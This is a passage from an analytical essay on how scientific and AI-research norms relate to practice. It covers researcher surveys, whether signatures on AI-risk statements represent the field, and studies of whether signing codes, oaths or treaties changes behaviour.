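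Ian Mitroff, who taught at the University of Pittsburgh's business school, tested this picture on scientists who studied the rocks from the Apollo missions. According to the abstract of *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), he followed 42 of the most prestigious for three and a half years and concluded that science also runs on opposing counter-norms. Later researchers turned these into pairs, which Nosek (2018), in *Improving openness and reproducibility of research*, put roughly as follows:

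| Merton's norm | Counter-norm |
| --- | --- |
| Communality: share findings openly | Secrecy: keep them to yourself |
| Universalism: judge research on its merits | Particularism: judge it by the researcher's reputation |
| Disinterestedness: work for knowledge and discovery | Self-interest: treat science as a competition |
| Organised scepticism: consider all new evidence, even against your own work | Organised dogmatism: spend your career promoting your own theories |

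Mitroff interviewed each scientist four times, between Apollo missions. *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research* reports that virtually all of them laughed at the idea of the unbiased, dispassionate observer. They admitted to bias and defended it. One said that without biased scientists "a lot of the sides of the argument would never be presented". Another said that nobody listens to neutral statements, so scientists make stronger claims in public than they believe.

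They did have limits. One scientist told Mitroff that most of his colleagues looked for data to support their theories, but he also insisted on "a clear distinction between not being objective and cheating". That distinction is a fairly subtle norm that scientists follow in practice, and it would be hard to write down without seeming to permit bias.

Mitroff conceded that many of the scientists' reasons might be rationalisations, but he thought even these were worth studying as the working rules of practising scientists. He also argued that the norms and counter-norms need each other. If any norm were unrestrained, he wrote, "science would probably collapse" (quoted by Phil Davis on a library licensing mailing list).

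This defence seems right for some of the pairs. A scientist who dropped every theory at its first bad result would abandon many good ones. The defence is weaker for judging work by its author's reputation, which mostly saves readers time. Whether or not the defence holds, someone who wrote a code of conduct by copying what the moon scientists did would have to include both columns of the table.

### What scientists say about themselves and their colleagues

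Anderson, Martinson and De Vries (2007), in *Normative dissonance in science*, surveyed 3,247 early- and mid-career scientists with funding from the US National Institutes of Health. They asked about the scientists' ideals, their own behaviour and the behaviour of other scientists. Olson (2020), in *Keynote Address*, a report of a talk by the psychologist Brian Nosek, gives the overall pattern:

| Question | Answer |
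| --- | --- |
| Do you endorse the norms? | A substantial majority do |
| Do you follow them yourself? | A substantial majority say they do |
| Do other scientists follow them? | An equally large majority think scientists routinely abandon them for the counter-norms |

These answers can't all be accurate unless the respondents behaved much better than the colleagues they had in mind. Otherwise, either most scientists follow the norms but misjudge each other, or most don't and many overrate their own behavior.

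In a survey of economists by Necker (2014), at least 60% rejected each questionable research practice, such as strategic behaviour while analysing results, yet 94% admitted to at least one practice that economists don't accept. Fewer than 4% admitted to inventing data or plagiarism, which almost everyone condemned. People seem to follow the clearest norms but break vaguer ones that they still believe in.

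On the other hand, Ferguson, Littman and colleagues (2023) found in *Survey of open science practices and attitudes in the social sciences* that social scientists underestimate how many of their colleagues have shared data or code online. They compared researchers' guesses with what people in the same discipline reported doing. This gap is an example of the pluralistic ignorance that public signatures can correct.

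Such mistakes can affect behaviour. Emily White of the Center for Open Science, the nonprofit that Nosek runs, writes that researchers who think their field supports an open practice follow it more often, even after accounting for their own support. Bicchieri's account predicts this, though the effect could partly run the other way, if people who share their data assume that others approve.

Anderson and colleagues found that scientists in competitive fields reported more counter-norm behaviour. Nosek blames incentives. Scientists need publications to get jobs and grants, and journals prefer neat, novel results to accurate but messy ones. In his blog post *No, it's not The Incentives—it's you*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni objects that scientists use this explanation to excuse themselves. They never accept it from Diederik Stapel, the Dutch psychologist who made up his data, although he also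 described himself as a good scientist in a bad system. Yarkoni has a point about blame, but someone who wants to change what thousands of researchers do still needs to know what they get rewarded for.

### Does it help to have a written statement?

*Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture* (Brooker and Allum, 2024) allows a comparison of written norms with personal conviction. It analyses a 2021 survey of 39,699 researchers, mostly in Europe, who reported how often in the previous three years they had engaged in eight questionable research practices, such as hiding results that weakened their theories.

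Brooker and Allum measured differences in questionable practices using standard deviations, a unit for how much people typically differ from one another. Researchers one standard deviation more committed to Merton's norms scored 0.15 lower. Those who said their institution had no written statement on research integrity scored 0.09 higher than those who knew it had one. Those who rated their workplace one standard deviation more collegial and free of harmful pressure scored 0.10 lower.

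All of these effects are small, and a survey taken at one time can't establish causation. Institutions that write a statement may simply be better run. Differences between institutions accounted for less than 1% of the variation in questionable practices, so even the best document could explain only a little of it. Researchers in industry scored about 0.2 higher than academics, a larger difference than the one associated with lacking a statement, which matters for a field as commercial as AI.

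A written statement and personal conviction may partly substitute for each other. Brooker and Allum report that a researcher's own commitment matters less where there is no statement, but their coefficients imply the reverse, since the link strengthens from −0.15 with a statement to −0.19 without one. That would make sense, because people without a statement have only their own standards to rely on.

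*Why researchers cut corners* (Brooker, 2026), a later survey of 3,050 researchers, examined each norm separately. Commitment to universalism and to organised scepticism was associated with fewer questionable practices (−0.14 and −0.15), while commitment to open sharing had only a weak association (−0.04). Pressure to publish was associated with more questionable practices (0.12), though slightly less strongly among researchers committed to universalism. The respondents had volunteered for further research after an earlier survey, so they may care more about integrity than most of their colleagues.

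### What machine-learning papers praise

Researchers' writing also gives evidence of the norms they practise. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) read the 100 most-cited papers from the field's two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They reasoned that researchers write such papers to please reviewers from their own field, so the papers show what researchers think the field values.

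The team went through the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper sentence by sentence, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and noted every quality that the authors presented as desirable. These were the most common:

| Value | Share of papers |
| --- | --- |
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation (working on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
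| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

Sixty-eight percent of the papers didn't mention any societal need that their work might serve, and 98% didn't mention any possible harm. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. At most two of the papers published after the 2017 Asilomar conference mentioned a possible harm.

This measurement was taken before NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. It also concerns what people put in papers, which isn't quite the same as what they care about. A researcher might worry a great deal about harm but leave it out because reviewers wouldn't reward it. That omission would still be good evidence of the norm in practice.

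*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022, using word lists to detect ten values. In computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, authors most often stressed performance, generalisation and novelty, much as Birhane and colleagues had found. But word lists miss subtler statements, and abstracts leave little room to discuss harm.

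In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) examined about 102,000 AI papers from 2014 to 2024 and classified 12% as having a main research question about society, with no clear trend over the decade. Their definition includes healthcare and misinformation as well as fairness and safety, so the share of papers mainly about AI's risks must be smaller. But the share of societal content produced by computer scientists working without people from other disciplines rose from 49% in 2014 to 71% in 2024.

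Thousands of people signed the Asilomar principles during that decade, and governments and companies published many lists of their own. If these texts changed what researchers chose to study, the change was too small or too slow to show up in the overall share. We can't learn from papers whether the texts changed what companies do before releasing a product.

### An example: corner-cutting on safety

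Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 June. In May one of its safety testers finds that the model sometimes gives dangerous advice, and a fix would take six weeks. Under the Race Avoidance principle, the company should fix the model and cooperate with other developers so that none of them has to rush. Several of the cases that the Partnership on AI lists on its page about publishing AI research show what it might get for doing so:

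| Decision | What the principle suggests | What the company or researcher may get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release | Wait for the fix | A rival uses the delay to launch a similar product without one |
| Publication | Withhold the dangerous details | Someone else publishes first and gets the credit |
| Hiring | Review risky research before publication | A talented young researcher joins a lab with no review, where publishing is easier |

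The manager worries about the rival, the researcher needs a publication, and the job candidate has a career to think about. Each decision is easy to defend on its own, and nobody has to oppose the principle to make it.

Small changes in what people expect from colleagues can have a large effect on whether anyone objects. Suppose five employees know about the flaw and any one of them could delay the release by objecting formally. If each has a 50% chance of objecting, the chance that nobody does is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If they have seen objectors lose promotions and each has only a 10% chance of objecting, the chance that nobody does is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. It would be higher still if they took one another's silence as a sign that the flaw wasn't serious.

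Another problem is that the principle doesn't specify which standard a lab must fall below to be "corner-cutting", so readers will probably use whatever is normal in the industry. By that measure, a lab that tests for two weeks is cutting corners if every other lab tests for eight, but not if competition has pushed them all down to two. The written norm can therefore weaken as practice does, even if its wording stays the same.

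Companies could bring their rewards closer to the principle by counting a serious flaw found before release as an achievement in promotion decisions, and by paying managers for launching safely and not only on time. Journals could let researchers register a discovery without publishing the details. The Partnership suggests that outside experts could advise on difficult publication decisions under non-disclosure agreements, so that companies needn't fear leaks to competitors. These changes wouldn't remove the pressure from rivals, but they would stop a company from adding to it.

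### Describing, changing or covering practice

A written norm describes practice when members of the group would already be shocked to see someone break it. Writing it down then mainly helps newcomers and outsiders. *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists* quotes the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman, who calls norms "standards by which actual behavior is judged". By that definition, a written norm can fairly describe practice even if people sometimes break it, as long as others disapprove when they do.

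When drafters want to change practice, a gap between the text and behaviour is normal at first, but it matters whether anyone is working to close it. In 2014 the journal *Psychological Science* began printing badges on articles whose authors shared their data. By 2020, according to Olson, 80% of its articles carried one. Other pressures for openness were growing in psychology at the time, so the badges can't be credited with all of the change. But they let readers see that colleagues were sharing data, which a statement in favour of openness wouldn't have done.

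A text is only a cover for practice when its main effect is to deflect criticism. AI researchers have sometimes treated impact statements this way. Markus and colleagues review earlier studies, which found that researchers often skipped the statements when they could, or wrote very little, and tended to stress benefits over risks. Some of this was probably due to confusion rather than cynicism, since many computer scientists said they didn't know how to discuss ethics well.

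It is hard to recognise from the outside when an organisation is using principles as cover, because it uses the same words as one that is sincerely reforming. The Partnership on AI gives the example of a company that adopts a very restrictive release policy in the name of responsibility when it wants to protect its intellectual property. A useful check is whether an organisation has made any sacrifice that it wouldn't have made without the written principles. Secrecy would have suited the company in the example anyway, so its policy is poor evidence of its motives.

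The same written norm can also describe what some readers already do and require change from others. One Asilomar principle calls for "a culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency" among AI researchers and developers. This roughly described how university researchers already worked in 2017, but companies that kept their methods secret would have had to change to follow it.

### Does good practice need a document?

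Some people would say that a healthy field doesn't need written principles. Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gave some support for this view in 2017, when he told Conn that AI researchers already had "quite remarkable norms when it comes to cooperation, trust and transparency". He said that they collaborated across universities and companies, and that bloggers called out bad practice. He also thought open publication was becoming a norm that put pressure on secretive companies, partly because good researchers were scarce enough to demand it.

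Nobody needed a list of principles to bring this about, and Merton's norms guided scientists long before he named them. Brooker and Allum's results suggest that conviction and a decent workplace matter at least as much as a document. A field with limited time might do better to train its students well and treat its junior researchers fairly.

But the openness that Avin described proved fragile. In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that gave no details of the model's size, hardware or training data, citing both competition and safety. Practised norms depend on people expecting others to follow them, so they can break down quickly when a prominent member stops. The written principle on transparency didn't prevent this either, which suggests that a field needs more than a vague principle when a lot of money is at stake.

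Mitroff reached a similar view about the moon scientists. He thought prescriptions about good scientific method weren't enough to keep scientists' feelings out of their judgements, but added that "they are necessary however".

How much a norm needs to be written down depends on who can see a breach and who suffers from it. The rule against training on test questions can probably stay unwritten, because other researchers lose out when someone breaks it and know how to look for the signs. A decision to shorten a model's safety tests is usually visible only inside the company, while the people it could harm are mostly outside. They can't know what the company's staff consider normal, so they need the standard in writing.

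## Whose views do the signatures represent?

Outsiders who quote a written norm to a company are in a stronger position if they can show that most of the field supports it. The signers are only the people who heard about the text, liked it well enough and were willing to put their names to it, so even a long list of signatures doesn't prove majority support, though it can appear to.

### Why a list of names isn't a survey

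If 1,000 researchers sign a statement, they make up 20% of a field of 5,000 but only 1% of a field of 100,000. In the smaller field, the view has substantial support even if everyone else rejects it.

The other 99,000 might mostly disagree, but they might also mostly agree. The number of signatures depends on how many people hear about the statement, how many of those agree with it, and how many of those get round to signing. Two very different fields of 100,000 could produce lists of the same length:

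| | Hear about it | Agree, of those who hear | Sign, of those who agree | Signatures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Popular view, little publicity | 5% | 40% | 50% | 1,000 |
| Unpopular view, wide publicity | 50% | 4% | 50% | 1,000 |

Support is ten times higher in the first field, but nobody could tell this from the names.

The size of the AI research field is hard to determine. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) counted 165,226 different authors on AI papers posted to a large online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. The 1,797 AI and robotics researchers who have signed the Asilomar principles equal about 1.1% of that number. The comparison is rough because the count includes scientists who only use AI as a tool, and some signers may have published nothing in those years.

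Signatures also spread through networks, since organisers send the text to people they know, who pass it on to others they know. *Comparing demographics of signatories to public letters on diversity* (2019) examines three open letters on diversity in mathematics. The two largest had 621 and 680 signatories, and only six people signed both. A reader who had seen only one of these letters would have had a poor idea of what mathematicians thought.

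People who don't sign may disagree, but they may also be cautious or may never have seen the text. A report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) suggests another reason for silence. AI went through several "winters", when overpromising led to disappointment, so researchers learned not to speculate about the future. Some leading academics broke this norm when they signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Others may have shared their worries but kept to the norm.

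### What surveys of AI researchers have found

Survey researchers choose whom to ask and can count the people who decline. In June 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors picked at random from their list. They analysed 4,260 responses. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", respondents most often named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). Only 3% named existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or do similarly irreversible harm.

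That share is small given how much attention the 2023 statement on extinction risk received. But the question asked for a single worry, and someone who answered "misinformation" could still have signed the statement. The result also depends on how the team sorted the answers. "Alignment and control" was a separate category with 4%. Including it, along with the categories for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment, would bring the total to at most 12%.

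Field (2025) got a very different impression by asking people to rate statements for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Of his 111 respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These people might sign a statement that AI's risks deserve attention but refuse to sign one that called those risks urgent.

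*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the best-known survey, is older. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for it in October 2023. In response to one question, researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

The closest comparison for the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence is AAAI's survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics. AAAI asked them about halting research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, until people could fully control it. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), most respondents either opposed a halt or thought nobody could enforce one.

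| Signed statement | Closest survey question | Who answered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority (2023) | What one thing most worries you about AI? | Authors of AI papers, 2024; response rate 4% or 7.6%, depending on the method | 3% named existential risk |
| Same | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 111 AI experts; response rate 10% | 77% agreed |
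| Same | How likely is AI to cause extinction or something similar? | 1,321 people in the 2023 survey; response rate 15% | Median of 5% |
| Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it (2025) | Should AGI research halt until people can fully control it? | AAAI survey of 475 people | Most opposed a halt or thought it unenforceable |

None of these questions matches the signed text exactly. A researcher could oppose halting work on AGI and still want to prohibit superintelligence, which would be far more capable. But the AAAI result is a good reason not to assume the 2025 signatures represent the field's view.

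The signatures probably understate support among the American public. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 US adults, in which 64% wanted to ban work on superhuman AI or suspend it until it was proven safe. That share of all US adults would be well over 100 million people, while the statement has 134,015 signatures worldwide. The institute wasn't a neutral pollster, because it also organised the statement, but even a large bias wouldn't explain a gap of that size.

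### How far can we trust the surveys?

Most people ignore surveys too. Suppose 15% of those invited respond, and 60% of respondents agree with a statement. Support among everyone invited could then be anywhere from 9%, if all nonrespondents disagree, to 94%, if they all agree.

The true error is probably much smaller than this. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the leader of the 2023 survey, explains that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that the group paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so the result wasn't due to people with a special interest in the subject. An organiser collecting signatures can't describe the topic so vaguely, because people have to know what they are signing.

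O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for asking researchers for the probability of extinction, which they think treats researchers as forecasters and hides the researchers' uncertainty. AI Impacts replied that the O'Donovan survey had a response rate of 4%, against 15% for its own. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started their survey. The 4% figure matches the 4,260 whose answers they used.

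Signatories choose to take part, much as people choose to attend a public event, and such groups can give very different answers from people surveyed from a list. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered nearly the same extinction question as the 2023 researchers. Their median answer before the event was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. Some of the difference may come from changes to the wording and two more years of AI progress, but much of it is probably due to who attends such events.

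Expert panels can also be unrepresentative. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in September 2025, some of whom were nominated by colleagues or nominated themselves through a public form. Most participants (79%) completed all three rounds, which shows that they were committed but not that they were typical.

An earlier survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), comes closer to combining a list of norms with a count of who supported them. Researchers asked 92 experts about 50 proposed practices for AI labs, and 51 of the experts replied. Only 4.5% of their ratings expressed disagreement, and no one disagreed with seven of the proposals. Readers can see that 41 people didn't reply, which a list of signatures wouldn't show, but they still have to trust the researchers' choice of the 92.

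Surveys can also make a disagreement public. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), 58% of the natural language processing researchers surveyed said AGI should be an important concern for their field. They guessed that their colleagues were similarly divided. Publishing these results made the controversy common knowledge, which a list of supporters could not have done.

### Why people signed the Pause letter

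On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted to know whether its signers agreed with it. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), they emailed the first hundred signers with public addresses and nearly all the early signers from MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews.

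Almost none of these people had much hope of a pause when they signed, though some wanted one. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be wise to step back and let everyone breathe. Others thought that six months was unrealistic or the wrong remedy. In a summary for Communications of the ACM, the students wrote that many interviewees neither expected nor advocated a pause, and that existential risk wasn't their main concern.

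Some signers disagreed with far more than the timing. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter.

People signed the letter because they all thought AI was moving too fast and wanted somebody to notice. Some hoped it would give companies an excuse to be careful. Others wanted to reach the public or governments. One of them, the roboticist Alan Winfield, said a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would.

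The organisers' expectations were similar. Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he hadn't expected the letter to stop companies from building more powerful models. The institute also warned in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that its explanations didn't necessarily reflect the signers' views.

The letter therefore gave governments decent evidence that many experts were worried about the speed of AI development, but poor evidence that they wanted a six-month pause. But this conclusion is based mostly on early signers, many of whom the institute had approached personally. People who found the letter online and signed it without being asked may have supported the pause more strongly.

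### Who drafted the Asilomar list?

The people who signed the Asilomar principles online had no say in their content. The organisers and conference participants had already decided it, so it matters who they were.

Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that most of the participants came from America and Europe, and that some had good connections in their own governments. When they discussed how to prevent an AI arms race, they realised they had no similar contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers. Alexander asked any such researchers who read his blog, or anyone who knew some, to get in touch.

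Researchers in China and Russia had little part in drafting the list. This was a serious gap, because the list asks developers to cooperate on safety and warns against an arms race in autonomous weapons. These researchers could sign afterwards, but they had little reason to regard the text as theirs. If they had been more involved, they might also have pointed out which forms of cooperation their governments would tolerate.

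Recent surveys haven't fully solved this problem. O'Donovan and colleagues offered their survey only in English, and just 8% of those who named a country worked in China. The 2026 expert panel was 43% North American and 8% Asian. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely than average to respond, but those who responded gave higher estimates of extinction risk. Better coverage of Asia might therefore show more concern about AI.

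Invitations also shaped the content of the principles. Hibbard refused to sign because the list included too little about transparency. He had attended the institute's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico but wasn't invited to Asilomar. He wrote that he or either of two colleagues could have argued there for a stronger principle. They might not have won 90% support, but the participants would have heard the case.

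Influence was probably uneven even among the people in the room. A Harvard philosophy professor moderated Alexander's table, explained the moral ideas behind each proposal, and led the group to an answer that seemed obviously correct in hindsight. Alexander's girlfriend said people at other tables "did everything short of come to blows". A different seating plan might have produced somewhat different suggestions.

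### Pressure to sign and pressure to stay silent

Signing can be awkward for employees whether or not they agree with a text. A junior researcher may worry that not signing will look disloyal if the chief executive has signed, and may lose a promotion for signing a statement the company dislikes.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and 300 of them agree with a statement. The number of signatures could vary enormously without anyone changing their mind:

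| Situation | Sign, of the 300 who agree | Sign, of the 700 who disagree | Signatures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Managers discourage signing | 10% | 0% | 30 |
| Managers stay out of it | 50% | 0% | 150 |
| Managers sign and encourage others | 80% | 10% | 310 |

In the last case, 70 of the 310 signers, or almost a quarter, don't agree with what they signed.

In July 2026, staff at several labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* alongside their bosses. By the count Mowshowitz quoted, the share of staff who signed was about three times as high at Anthropic, whose chief executive signed, as at OpenAI. Pressure from leadership could explain some of this difference. But Anthropic may also attract people who worry more about AI, and the organisers may have known more people there.

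So few people signed that a missing name wouldn't have stood out at Anthropic as a whole, but it might have in a team of eight where the manager and six colleagues had signed. Company-wide percentages can't rule out pressure to sign within a team.

Fear of signing is easier to detect, because some people sign anonymously. That option helps, but not for employees who don't trust the organisers to keep their names secret. People may also want anonymity when they express doubts. Some of the Pause letter's signers, including the one who hadn't read the whole letter, would only speak to Struckman and Kupiec anonymously.

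Organisers could reduce pressure from senior staff by hiding their names until everyone else has decided. A better check would be a confidential survey in which an outside group asks a random sample of employees whether they agree with the same sentence. If 60% agreed but only 4% had signed, readers would know that the list greatly understated support.

### When influential names are enough

A defender of signed statements could reply that a norm can hold without the support of typical researchers. Suppose ten executives decide when the leading labs start their largest training runs. If all ten promise to test each model first and keep their word, the norm holds even if 100,000 other researchers have never heard of it. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers of *Pacing the Frontier* concentrated on senior people, and on this view they were right to do so.

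This reply works when a few people control the conduct in question, but not when someone offers the signatures as evidence of what scientists think. A minister who wants to know whether AI researchers expect a catastrophe learns more from a random sample of 500 researchers than from ten famous signatories, because famous researchers may be famous partly for holding unusual views.

It also fails when a norm depends on ordinary staff. Safety testers may not bother to report a flaw if they think their executives signed for show.

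Influential signers may also have interests of their own. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts that critics of the 2023 letters accused some notable signers of trying to shut out competitors. Others pointed out that some signers ran AI companies and could have paused development themselves. An executive's power to act makes their signature valuable, but it is also a reason to ask what they stand to gain.

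Finally, the list may lack someone whose cooperation is essential. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was the only major American lab missing from the July 2026 signatures. Its owner, Elon Musk, backed a slowdown that September, but until then the other labs had to plan for a rival that might not join them.

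## Does signing change what people do?

Even an influential signer who keeps to a text might have behaved the same way without signing it. When signers behave better than other people, signing may have changed them, or they may be people who would have behaved well anyway.

### How selection can pass for an effect

Suppose a journal asks 1,000 researchers to sign a promise to share their data. Half of them are keen on sharing, and 90% of these share their data whether or not they sign. The other half are reluctant, and only 10% of them share, again whether or not they sign. The promise therefore changes nobody's behaviour, but keen researchers are much more likely to sign it:

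| | Signed | Didn't sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keen researchers | 360 of 400 share (90%) | 90 of 100 share (90%) |
| Reluctant researchers | 10 of 100 share (10%) | 40 of 400 share (10%) |
| Everyone | 370 of 500 share (74%) | 130 of 500 share (26%) |

The whole gap of 48 percentage points in data sharing between signers and non-signers is a selection effect, meaning that it existed before anyone signed. The journal could still truthfully announce that signers share their data almost three times as often as non-signers.

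Someone who knew which researchers were keen could compare signers with equally keen non-signers and see that the promise had done nothing, but usually nobody knows this. Comparing signers' behavior before and after they signed doesn't fully solve the problem, because people may sign just after they become keen.

Organisers can't force people to sign, so the best way to measure the effect of signing is to invite a random half of a group to sign and compare everyone they invited with everyone they didn't. Suppose 50% of the invited researchers sign, compared with 10% of the others, and the data-sharing rate is 4 percentage points higher in the invited group. If the invitation affected sharing only by getting people to sign, then signing raised the rate by about 4/0.4, or 10 percentage points, among the people who signed because they were invited.

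### Do treaties constrain governments or screen them?

Governments don't sign treaties at random, so political scientists have to separate the two explanations statistically. Von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) examines Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for imports and other everyday international transactions. Beth Simmons had found in 2000 that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely than other countries to impose such restrictions.

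Von Stein used Simmons's data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997 and found that much of the change came before countries signed. The share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, starting about four years before signing. This fits IMF practice, since its staff usually encourage countries to lift restrictions before signing. Even long before signing, countries that eventually signed were less likely to have restrictions than countries that never signed.

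Some of a government's reasons for signing, such as its commitment to open trade, are hard to measure. If these are unrelated to its unmeasured reasons for restricting payments, researchers can estimate the treaty's effect by comparing signatories with other countries after adjusting for the differences they can measure. But if governments with stronger unmeasured reasons to sign tend to have weaker unmeasured reasons to restrict payments, this comparison overstates the treaty's effect, because signatories would have been less inclined to restrict payments even without it.

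Von Stein estimated the correlation among signatories at −0.53. After she corrected for it, signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to bring restrictions back in the first year after lifting them, and had almost no effect after that. She estimated that selection accounted for 31% to 95% of the apparent effect, depending on how long ago the country had lifted its restrictions. She concluded that the treaty mainly screened for governments that already intended to comply.

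Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can do both. A government may also lift its restrictions early because it plans to sign, in which case the treaty partly caused the early change. They argued that most of the gap between the two estimates came from other statistical choices, such as how to account for the time since a country's last restriction.

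They then matched between 42 and 47 new signatories with non-signatories that had similar economies, trade policies and records of restrictions. A year after signing, the signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1.

Matching can't remove differences that nobody measured, though. A government that decided to open its economy in March and signed in September would have looked just like its match until that year. The IMF also generally didn't let countries sign while they still had restrictions, so part of the fall may reflect the entry requirement rather than the promise. The treaty probably had some effect, but the size of that effect is very uncertain.

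Whether signing changes behavior may also depend on the treaty. *Guest Post by Yon Lupu* describes a study of three human rights agreements. Ratifying the convention on discrimination against women appears to have significantly improved women's rights, but ratifying the convention against torture or the covenant on civil and political rights had no significant effect on torture or extrajudicial killing.

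### Does reading a code change developers' decisions?

Experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers decide at random who sees a text. The experiment closest to AI concerns the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the US.

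Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, many adapted from real questions on an online forum for programmers. For each one, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

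The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write such software, as were 21 of the 56 who hadn't.

This is decent evidence that showing people a general code does little, but it has limits. Nobody signed anything, and participants reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do in practice. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested what the code added to that reminder. With groups this small, McNamara and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect. Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results, and several found fewer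 unethical decisions when people had a code.

Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen case when asked whether they recognised any news stories, and none of them were willing to write the software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that such stories might influence developers more than a code of ethics does. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't choose at random which students knew about the scandal, and students who follow news about corporate fraud may have cared more about honesty to begin with.

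### The signature at the top of the form

In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than if they signed at the bottom. They suggested that signing first makes people think about ethics before they have a chance to cheat. Moving the signature line was cheap and easy to copy, and governments around the world worked to apply the finding.

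The evidence came from three experiments. In two small laboratory studies, with 101 and 60 participants, people reported their earnings from a puzzle task and their travel expenses on a mock tax form. Fewer people cheated when they signed at the top. The third study used forms from 13,488 customers of a car insurer, who reported their odometer readings. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 26,100 miles since their last reading, compared with 23,700 for the others. Shu and her colleagues took the higher figure as a sign of honesty, since drivers can save money by reporting fewer miles.

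All five original researchers later joined two others in a paper that contradicted their finding that signing first makes people more honest. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, reported six new studies with 5,794 participants in total. None found that people were more honest when they signed first. The last study repeated the original laboratory experiment, the first of those in the earlier work, with 1,235 people. The original effect was very large, at about one standard deviation, but the new estimate was 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

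Kristal and colleagues also pointed out a problem in the insurance data. Before the experiment, customers assigned to sign at the bottom averaged about 75,000 miles on their odometers, while the other group averaged about 60,000. Random assignment would almost never produce a gap that large between groups of this size.

In August 2021 the research-integrity blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted the 2012 paper the following month. In 2023 Data Colada also reported evidence of tampering in the data from the first laboratory experiment.

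The retraction removes the evidence for moving a signature from the bottom of a form to the top. It doesn't show whether signing is better than not signing, because everybody in the main comparison signed. Kristal and colleagues explicitly left that question open.

### Do honesty oaths work?

Some experiments compare people who make a promise with people who don't. In *Collective Honesty?*, 2 of 20 people who signed at the top of a form exaggerated how many puzzles they had solved, against 9 of 23 who filled in a form without a signature. The groups were so small that if one more signer had exaggerated, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

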